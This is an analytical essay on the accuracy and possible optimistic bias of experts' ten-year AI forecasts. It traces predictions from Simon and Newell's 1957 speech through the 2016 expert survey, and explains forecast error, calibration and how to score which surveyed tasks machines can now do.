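# How accurate experts' ten-year forecasts of AI progress have been, and whether they lean towards optimism

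## What a ten-year AI forecast is and what counts as upward bias

A ten-year AI forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it, or how it will affect the economy roughly ten years after the forecast. Specialists have forecast AI progress since the field began. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants in the Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting in the 1950s, answered a poll about future progress.

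Forecasters have an upward bias if they consistently expect more progress than occurs, or expect it sooner than it occurs. A downward bias is the reverse. Upward bias is usually called optimism, but the word refers only to the pace of progress, so a researcher who thinks that machines will soon outdo people at everything, and that this will end badly, counts as an optimist.

### Who makes the forecasts, and why so few have a verdict

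There is no formal qualification for expertise on the future of AI, so anyone who studies experts' forecasts has to decide who counts as an expert. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited everyone with a paper at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people answered. Their survey, conducted in 2016, supplies a large set of explicit ten-year forecasts that came due in 2026. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited a broader group: employees of the companies behind the leading models, policy researchers, economists, and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts and usually no special knowledge of AI.

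Experts in a subject are not always better than other people at forecasting it. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. They found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Because they had no proper test of competence, they counted as an expert anyone who had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They also suspected that experts have a career interest in exaggerating the importance of what they study. An AI researcher with the same interest would forecast too much AI progress. This is a reason to check AI forecasts for upward bias, but it isn't evidence that the bias exists.

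The ten-year horizon comes largely from the needs of the people who use forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget figures for the US Congress, projects the federal budget ten years ahead and lists those projections as a main use of its economic forecast (CBO, 2025). In forecasting AI, Grace and colleagues had in mind slow public work such as rebuilding infrastructure and adapting laws. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that AI safety and governance researchers need some idea of the timetable to choose what to work on.

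Few long-range forecasts are ever judged right or wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for large collections of scored forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could use. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would count. Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Most forecasters had not stated how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good record for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. The forecasters also had little reason to take care, since even in the best-known exercises he found no sign that the organisers or their funders had ever checked the forecasts.

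Researchers who set up an experiment on ten-year forecasts must also wait ten years for the result. Tetlock and colleagues asked their questions in 1988 and 1997 and could not score all the answers until 2022. Even CBO (2023), with decades of records, evaluates its forecasts only at two and five years, partly because its forecasts from before 1992 covered only six years. The shortage of scored forecasts is acute in AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, conclude that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Grace and colleagues noted at the time of their survey that respondents expected many milestones within a decade, so the answers could later be used to check the experts' accuracy.

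### Three forms of forecast

A forecaster can give a probability for a date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that their median expert sees a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. (That is a horizon of fifteen years, but the form is the same.)

A forecaster can also give the year by which an event will reach a given probability. Respondents to the 2016 survey, taken together, gave machines a 50% chance of driving a truck better than people by 2027.

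A forecast can also give a quantity at a date. Karger and colleagues cite Arnon's 2025 projection that AI will have raised productivity and output by 1.5% in 2035. Forecasters often use a projected quantity to derive a date. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. They were right, though they were forecasting only two years ahead.

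Survey designers can ask for a forecast in two ways. In the fixed-years wording, they name a date and ask how likely the event is to have happened by then. In the fixed-probabilities wording, they name a probability and ask for the year when the event will be that likely to have happened. Both give points on the same curve, on which the chance that the event has happened rises over time. Grace and colleagues used both and point out that they are logically equivalent, but the wording affected respondents' answers to every question about timing. Earlier research gave no clear guidance on which wording leads to more accurate forecasts, so the researchers averaged the two. Any bias in the answers may therefore come partly from the wording of the question.

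Forecasters might misjudge the probability for a distant date because they combine yearly chances incorrectly. Suppose there is a 7% chance each year that machines will master some task, if they have not done so already. The chance over *T* years is then 1 − (1 − 0.07)^*T*, which for ten years is about 52%. Adding the yearly chances gives 70%, and averaging them gives 7%. Tetlock and colleagues describe the tendency to underestimate how fast such chances accumulate as well replicated, and it would bias a ten-year AI forecast downward. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If it rises from 7%, as one might expect while investment grows, the ten-year probability is higher than 52%.

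### Forecast error, bias, accuracy and calibration

Forecast error is forecast progress minus actual progress, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. CBO also subtracts actual values from projected ones, and CBO (2017) uses "upward bias" to describe forecasts that tend to be too high. The calculation differs for each form of forecast. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Form of forecast | Forecast error | Example |
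|---|---|---|
| Quantity at a date | Forecast amount minus realised amount | 80% of test questions forecast, 70% realised: +10 points |
| Date for a probability | Realised year minus forecast year | 2024 forecast, 2027 realised: +3 years |
| Probability for a date | Sum of the probabilities minus the number of events that happened | 20 events at 60% each, 9 happened: 12 − 9 = +3 events |

The subtraction runs the other way for dates because an earlier date means faster progress. It must also run the other way for any quantity that falls as things improve, such as the cost of running a system or its rate of mistakes. (CBO's five-year forecasts of unemployment have been slightly too low on average, a negative error that is nonetheless rosy.)

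If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2024, its arrival in 2027 doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, because half of all events forecast this way should happen after the given year. If the event still hasn't happened, we know only the minimum size of the error, which grows as time passes.

The probabilities in the last row add up to the expected count, which is the number of events that should happen on average if the forecasts are unbiased.

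Bias is the average error over many forecasts. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the outcomes, regardless of the direction of the error. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Suppose that in 2016 three people estimated the probability that machines would be able to do each of ten tasks by 2026, and that machines could do five of them by then. Ada gave 10% to each of those five tasks and 90% to each of the others. Ben gave 50% to every task. Cleo gave 80% to each of the five that machines could do and 40% to each of the others. The table shows their Brier scores, which measure accuracy as the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if machines could do the task and 0 if they could not. Lower scores are better.

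| Forecaster | Expected count | Events that happened | Error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0.10 |

Ada is unbiased, but her forecasts are about as inaccurate as they could be. She overestimates the chances of five tasks by exactly as much as she underestimates the chances of the others. She is also badly calibrated, since nothing she gave a 90% chance happened. Ben is unbiased and perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use his forecasts to tell which tasks to prepare for. Cleo leans towards optimism, but her forecasts are the most useful of the three. Forecasts that are well calibrated at every level of probability must have no overall bias, but unbiased forecasts can still be badly calibrated, as Ada's are.

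Real forecasters produce the same pattern in milder form. CBO (2007) warns that a small average error can result from large errors that happen to balance. According to CBO's 2023 review, the average error in its two-year forecasts of the unemployment rate between 1980 and 2021 was within 0.05 percentage points of zero, but the root mean square error (square the errors, average them, take the square root) was 1 percentage point. Its five-year forecasts of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills did lean one way, with an average error of +1.2 points and a root mean square error of 1.6.

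Because bias is defined as consistent error, a positive average error is not enough to establish it. The same CBO review shows that the agency, the White House and a panel of about fifty private forecasters tended to make large errors in the same periods, because the same surprises affected them all. AI forecasts for the same year can also be wrong together. One unexpected method can bring twenty tasks within reach at once, so thirty questions answered by 350 people provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than there are answers. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years, so Brier scores are a fair way to rank people only if they answered the same questions.

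### Capability, adoption and economic effect

Capability is what a system can do at a stated cost and reliability. Adoption is how much people and firms use it. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, wages and employment. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. Sarma and colleagues cite historical work that found no measurable gain in productivity for decades after the introduction of electricity. Someone who correctly predicted what electric motors could do, but expected factories to become more productive at once, would have been decades early about the economic effect. Sarma and colleagues report a similar gap for recent AI. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch in late 2022, while a study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024.

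Karger and colleagues call forecasts of AI's economic effects "joint forecasts", because they combine predictions of what AI will be able to do and how fast it will spread. To separate the two, they described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030 and told respondents to ignore adoption when choosing between them. On average, the economists gave a combined 61.4% probability to the moderate and rapid scenarios. In the moderate scenario, software can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Even assuming the rapid scenario, in which machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, the economists forecast growth of 3.5%.

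If growth in 2030 is 2.5%, these forecasters will have been right about the economy, but not necessarily about AI. They may have overestimated how capable AI would become while underestimating its effect on growth. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Judging how well experts foresee AI progress therefore has to start with their forecasts of capability.

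Forecasts can depend on how the question is worded. The 2016 respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, within 45 years, but for the full automation of labour the figure was 122 years. Both questions concern capability, since full automation was defined as the point when machines *could be built* to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The 77-year gap comes from how people responded to two descriptions of nearly the same thing. Sarma and colleagues explain such later dates by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the 2016 definition doesn't include deployment.

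### What drives progress, and the questions to answer

Any forecast of AI capability depends on some view of the drivers, the inputs that cause AI to progress. Computing power is how much calculation developers can devote to building and running a system. Algorithms are the methods by which systems learn and work, and algorithmic efficiency measures how much improved methods reduce the computing power needed for the same performance. Data are the text, images and other records from which systems learn. Research effort is the work of finding better methods. Money pays for all of these. Effective compute, a common summary, is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

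The first question is how experts' ten-year forecasts compare with what happened, and whether the errors lean towards optimism or pessimism. The second is whether any optimism remains after excluding crisis periods, the years in which an outside shock or a collapse of funding disrupts progress. AI has had such collapses, known as AI winters, and failing to foresee one is a different mistake from expecting too much in ordinary years. The third is what follows from the difficulty of measuring the drivers of progress, such as computing power. A forecaster who expected too little progress may have underestimated how much computing power developers would buy, or may have foreseen the purchases and underestimated what they would achieve. Telling these mistakes apart requires a reliable measure of the driver, and each calls for a different correction to the next forecast.

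## Which forecasts to count, from 1957 to 2015

How optimistic experts were before the large surveys depends on which forecasts one counts. The famous predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were nearly all far too early. A 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists was less optimistic, at least over ten years, because few of them expected anything dramatic that soon.

### Four predictions from 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Allen Newell, who had together built one of the first programs that could prove theorems, wrote the speech and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years. The Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them with much of the surrounding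 argument.

| Prediction for 1967 | Whether and when it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov: 30 years late |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 on a lenient reading, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Disputed; David Cope's composing programs of the 1980s and 1990s are a common candidate |
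| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs | It has not |

Only the chess prediction has a clear date when it came true, and few people object that Deep Blue won a match rather than the title. The program that settled the Robbins conjecture found its own proof, but it didn't discover the theorem, because mathematicians had posed the problem decades earlier. People can also disagree about whether the theorem was important. The music prediction is vaguer still. Simon told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting, so a generous grader could have called the prediction true within the ten years.

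The exact wording of the psychology prediction matters. Conversable Economist quotes it as saying that most theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Psychologists had always stated theories in words, so in that form the prediction could hardly fail. The published speech specifies qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs, which is a much bolder claim. Newell spent the rest of his career on theories of this kind. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), his last book, published in 1990, recorded progress towards a general theory of the mind. That is less than the prediction required, which was for most theories in psychology to take this form.

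On the usual reading, none of the four predictions came true on time. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, but if they had meant 80% for each, the expected count would be 3.2 and the error +3.2 events. That error is large, but the four misses are not independent, because all the predictions rested on Simon and Newell's belief that they had begun to understand how people solve problems that have no fixed procedure, and that programs using similar rules of thumb would soon work almost everywhere. They did warn that successful examples were "still very few".

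Conversable Economist infers from the speech that leading experts may be so excited by advances in their field that they understate the difficulties. That may be true, but one speech by two people is weak evidence for it, and people still quote this one partly because it was so wrong. A writer for Fortune (1958) made a similar claim about computers and theorems at about the same time, but wrote "someday" instead of giving a deadline as Simon and Newell did. Without a deadline, that forecast can't be scored, and nobody cites it as a failure.

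### What other early researchers expected

In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their original sources. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate what the best-known predictions claimed.

The least reliably sourced forecast comes from *Life* magazine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that the article described demonstrations Darrach had never seen. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald". If the quotation is genuine, it is among the worst ten-year forecasts on record,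 but I have not counted it because the evidence that Minsky said it is too weak.

Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This is a genuine forecast, but it is harder to interpret. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. That doesn't settle what Simon meant, because people can keep a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if machines are better by a wider margin at something else. On either reading, the technical claim failed, since no machine could drive an excavator around a building site unaided in 1980.

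I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, revised his dates over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, so between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. The three forecasts, which are not quite of the same event, looked 20, 16 and 24 years ahead.

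All three of Good's dates were too early, but none was a failed ten-year forecast. When he said in 1962 that the great change would come in 1978, he implied that it would probably not come by 1972, and he was right about that. Critics who list his misses alongside the forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967 are mixing forecasts with very different horizons.

Some early researchers made cautious forecasts that held up well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that engineers would almost certainly have much smaller components within a decade, a reduction comparable to the one transistors had brought. By 1971 they could put a whole processor on a chip. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in programming with rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough.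 This forecast held up well too, since neural networks remained a minor line of research until the mid-1980s. Shannon also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, though he gave no date.

### The poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, reported the first known poll on human-level AI in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). The respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

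In *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015), Katja Grace, who later led the 2016 survey, remarks that these respondents don't seem especially optimistic. When she wrote, almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. But the 50-year forecasts came due in 2022, and unless the first version of ChatGPT counts as having adult human intelligence, about 59% of the respondents had chosen too early a date.

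The same answers look accurate as ten-year forecasts. Almost three quarters of the respondents expected no human-level machine before 1992, so they were right that there would be none by 1982. AI Impacts describes the answers as split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer, which suggests that few people expected one within ten. This was an easy forecast, and it doesn't show that the respondents could have predicted what machines would do by 1982. The answers also show that Simon's confidence in 1957 is a poor guide to what most of his colleagues believed fifteen years later.

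The poll has serious gaps. AI Impacts could not establish how the organisers chose the respondents, or whether Michie ran the poll himself. No response rate is available, and the respondents don't seem to have had a chance to say how confident they were.

They may also have had reasons to sound cautious. In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of their research, and decided that action could wait until machines were more capable. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, draws on archives to argue that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate about social effects, and were partly motivated by threats to their funding. But worries about money can also make researchers less cautious. Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, recalling in 1982 that when funds were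 scarce the field became locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration". So a career interest in AI doesn't reliably produce early dates, because its effect depends on what funders want to hear.

### When a target counts as a forecast

Governments have also committed themselves to dates. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored funds for AI that it had cut in the 1970s. The Japanese project ran from 1982 to 1992 and produced working parallel computers designed for logical inference, but no machines that could reason and converse like people. In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a programme called Strategic Computing, whose goals included a vehicle that could drive itself across country. No entrant finished the desert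 race for driverless vehicles that DARPA held in 2004.

Whether these are failed forecasts depends on what the planners believed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, classify a plan as a conditional prediction that anyone who carries it out will succeed. On that view, both programmes erred towards optimism. But planners can reasonably pursue a target with a one-in-five chance of success if success would be valuable enough. Announcing such a target can also help them get money from a ministry that will not pay for modest ones. Unless the planners stated a probability, we can tell from a missed target what they hoped for, but we have to guess how likely they thought success was.

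The same problem affects a well-known story about John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and Moravec reported it 25 years later. By 1972 McCarthy himself thought nobody could say how long human-level AI would take, because some of the fundamental discoveries had yet to be made.

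Many researchers in the 1980s expected less than the programmes promised. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of those years was mainly about expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge of a narrow task. Some of that excitement had a basis, since by 1986 one such program was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. But in 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues that expectations had risen too high and could end in disaster, and they introduced the term "AI winter". The decade therefore looks optimistic or rather gloomy depending on whether one counts the government programmes or that panel.

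### A collection of 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala analysed a large collection of forecasts rather than relying on anecdotes. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance. When someone predicted a machine slightly below or far above human level and gave no other date, he used that date unadjusted, reasoning that the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

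The most common forecast was that human-level AI was about twenty years away, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting it 16 to 25 years away. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and late enough that nobody will check the forecast during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

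The cluster of forecasts at twenty years looks suspicious, but it doesn't show how large the error is. A twenty-year forecast made in 1960 was wrong by decades, while one made in 2010 was for 2030, which hasn't arrived yet.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the failed predictions had the same distribution of horizons as the rest, and suspected that newer forecasts suffered from the same biases. The comparison is weak evidence of this. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early. Forecasters who were too pessimistic, if there were any, could not yet be shown to be wrong. Until an event happens, a set of predicted dates for it can only show errors of optimism, whatever the forecasters' actual bias.

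Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, rested on a mistake that Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The data did not record whether each forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how the forecaster had reached the prediction, and one of its eight categories was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no further reasons and other people who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala apparently treated the 62 predictions in that category as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's. Some people therefore appeared in both groups, including Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Brad Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, appeared among the experts.

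Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. (AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across a wide range of tasks.)

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
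| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, though each group is small and Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. One likely reason is that people who think human-level AI is close are more inclined to work on it. How optimistic the experts in this collection appear therefore depends heavily on how many of them are AGI researchers.

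The collection also depends on where the collectors looked. Muehlhauser examined an edited version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute's researchers moved in much the same circles as the futurists, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts. The collection also contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third, all by extending trends in computing power until computers matched an estimate of the brain's.

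Because results are scarce, Armstrong and Sotala recommend scoring forecasters on events that come sooner. Kurzweil is an obvious candidate because in 1999 he published a long list of predictions for 2009. He used reasoning of the kind Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable*, in which each technology improves exponentially and then levels off, but a new one takes over before progress stalls, so the overall trend continues. Kurzweil later judged the great majority of his predictions correct, but outside volunteers who graded the list accepted far fewer.

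The list is hard to grade largely because it mixes capability with adoption. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by dictating to speech recognition software. Such software was on sale well before 2009, but most people kept typing. A grader who considers what the software could do will score this prediction higher than one who considers how people used it.

### Who leaves a date behind

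Optimists are more likely than sceptics to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no view on how fast the field would move towards human-level intelligence, and he suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. To take an invented example, suppose there were 100 AI researchers in 1960 and 20 of them expected human-level AI within twenty years. If 10 of those 20 published a date but only 4 of the other 80 did, 10 of the 14 published forecasts (71%) would be optimistic, although only 20% of the researchers were.

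Sceptics who did speak up often made no forecast that could be scored. In a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait, and admitted that he didn't know what would happen. Muehlhauser thinks that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI methods of the day in 1965, was largely right for roughly the right reasons. But a sound argument that one method will fail isn't a forecast of when another will succeed. Fisher and Severini describe the sceptics of AI as an eclectic group, united only by their disbelief, so there is no common forecast to compare with the optimists' dates.

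Some other doubts are known only from later recollections. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who recalls laughing at the prediction of a computer champion because he knew too much about chess. His doubt proved correct, but he told the story after the result was known, and he places the speech in 1956, a year too early. If people who believed the prediction were less eager to say so later, recollections like this would make the experts of the time look wiser than they were. Published dates make experts look less wise than they were.

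Failures are also easier to remember than successes. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 forecasters from the past 75 years, each with a deadline that passed unmet, and all but one aimed too early. Keenable calls it a curated sample, and its ratio of 22 to 1 is almost no evidence of how often forecasters are right, since a correct forecast could not get onto the list. The ratio is a poor guide even to the direction of errors, because a forecast that something will happen by 1980 fails conspicuously when 1980 ends, whereas someone who expected a breakthrough in 2050 and saw it in 2020 has missed no deadline. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases closely. Studying famous cases can show how a forecaster went wrong, but not how often forecasters go wrong.

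### What a survey can and cannot fix

A survey largely removes the first of these problems, because researchers choose whom to ask before they know the answers, and they ask people who would never have published a date as well as those who would. If they also report how many people they invited, readers can work out how much the missing answers might change the result.

Suppose that 100 researchers receive a questionnaire, 40 reply, and 10 of those expect some event within ten years. The share among those who replied is 25%, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 60 expects the event, to 70%, if all of them do. That range is wide, but we can't calculate even that for a collection of published predictions, because nobody knows how many people had an opinion and kept it to themselves. The 1972 poll falls between these two cases. It reached people who might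 otherwise have said nothing, but without a response rate we can't tell how many ignored it.

Muehlhauser knows of no further survey of experts on human-level AI until 2005. In 2012 and 2013, four groups of experts were sent a questionnaire on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. HLMI did not arrive by 2022, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this result can't be evidence of an upward bias. If HLMI had arrived by then, it would have strongly suggested a downward bias.

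Any survey still involves some selection. The organisers decide who counts as an expert, and Armstrong's regrouped data suggest that AGI researchers would give earlier dates than AI researchers in general. People who find the subject exciting or alarming may also be more likely to reply. The organisers also choose which events to ask about. If they ask only about human-level AI, the only errors visible so far will be forecasts that were too early, as in Armstrong and Sotala's data. If they ask about many smaller tasks, as the 2016 survey did, forecasts can prove either too early or too late within ten years.

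## Deciding which of the 2016 survey's tasks machines can now do

Scoring the 2016 survey's ten-year forecasts requires deciding which of its 32 tasks machines can now do, and the answer is still debatable for more than half of them.

### What Grace and colleagues asked

Grace and colleagues got answers from 21% of the 1,634 conference authors they invited. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They found that respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but came from much the same regions. For the physical tasks, a bigger concern is that few respondents are likely to have been robotics specialists, since both conferences, NIPS and ICML, are about machine learning.

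Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, in either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities wording. Between 24 and 52 people considered each task. If the two wordings were equally common, each fixed-years median for ten years is based on only about 12 to 26 answers.

Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This keeps commercial interest out of the forecasts but makes them harder to check. A machine that does a task proves that the task is feasible, but if no such machine exists, the reason may only be that nobody has chosen to build one.

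Respondents answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so the ten years ended between the same dates in 2026. Later demonstrations can still count, because a task was feasible in June 2026 if a laboratory could have started work then and finished the following spring. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, allowed for this by treating whatever laboratories had publicly done by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier. By the same rule, demonstrations up to June 2027 count towards the ten-year forecasts, so the number of tasks judged feasible may still rise.

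### Two verdicts from 2023

Levermore judged that machines could do 10 of the 32 tasks, with 90% confidence that the right number was between 7 and 15. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), counted the same 10 plus the history essay. Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's article, so their agreement on the other 31 tasks is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be. Within days of publishing, Levermore stopped counting StarCraft as done and started counting the explanation of moves in computer games.

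The essay task was to write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander said AI first managed this in 2023. Levermore said AI had not done it, because he couldn't find an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and he thought someone would have publicised one. A commenter on Levermore's article described asking ChatGPT for 1,200 words on the survey's example, how whaling affected the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade.

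Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, but he did not change his table because he was counting only what laboratories had made public by February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, two weeks after he published, and had finished training it the previous August. So when Levermore answered no, one of the best-resourced laboratories probably already had a system that could write the essay. By the survey's definition the right answer was therefore yes, though few people outside OpenAI could have known this.

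Machines could clearly do the essay task by 2026, unless "plagiarism detectors" includes software that tries to recognise machine-written text. The respondents could hardly have meant that, since plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for copied passages. Many schools now use both kinds of software, and an original essay by a machine could pass the check for copying but still be flagged as machine-written.

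Short labels can also make a task seem harder or easier than the one in the survey. Alexander's table describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", but the survey asked only for the standard of the median employee in a clothing shop. Levermore's label for the running task is to beat "a human" over five kilometres, but the survey specified the fastest human runners.

### The Putnam competition

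The Putnam is an annual six-hour mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems worth ten points each. The survey's task was to perform as well as the best human entrants, and the median respondent gave machines a 5% chance of doing so within ten years.

The best of 4,335 students scored 110 points on the Putnam exam of 6 December 2025, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The startup Axiom tried the same problems with its program AxiomProver. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official proctor handed over the problems as each half of the exam began, and that the program solved all twelve without human help. AxiomProver wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records that the program finished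 eight of the problems before the exam ended and the other four over the following days.

Whether this was as good as the best students depends on whether the six-hour limit counts. If it does, AxiomProver fell short, because eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, 30 fewer than the top student earned in the same time. The competition's markers also didn't grade its answers. Other people can check the published proofs by computer, which is in some ways a stricter test, but they still have to make sure that the formal version of each problem matches the one on the exam paper.

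These objections are much weaker when the question is what was feasible. The task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could have met the time limit by June 2027, even if none had met it in December 2025. Axiom had come within four problems of doing so after a few months of work. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post that checks AI milestones, reports that in July 2026 several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year earlier, every system had failed on its hardest problem.

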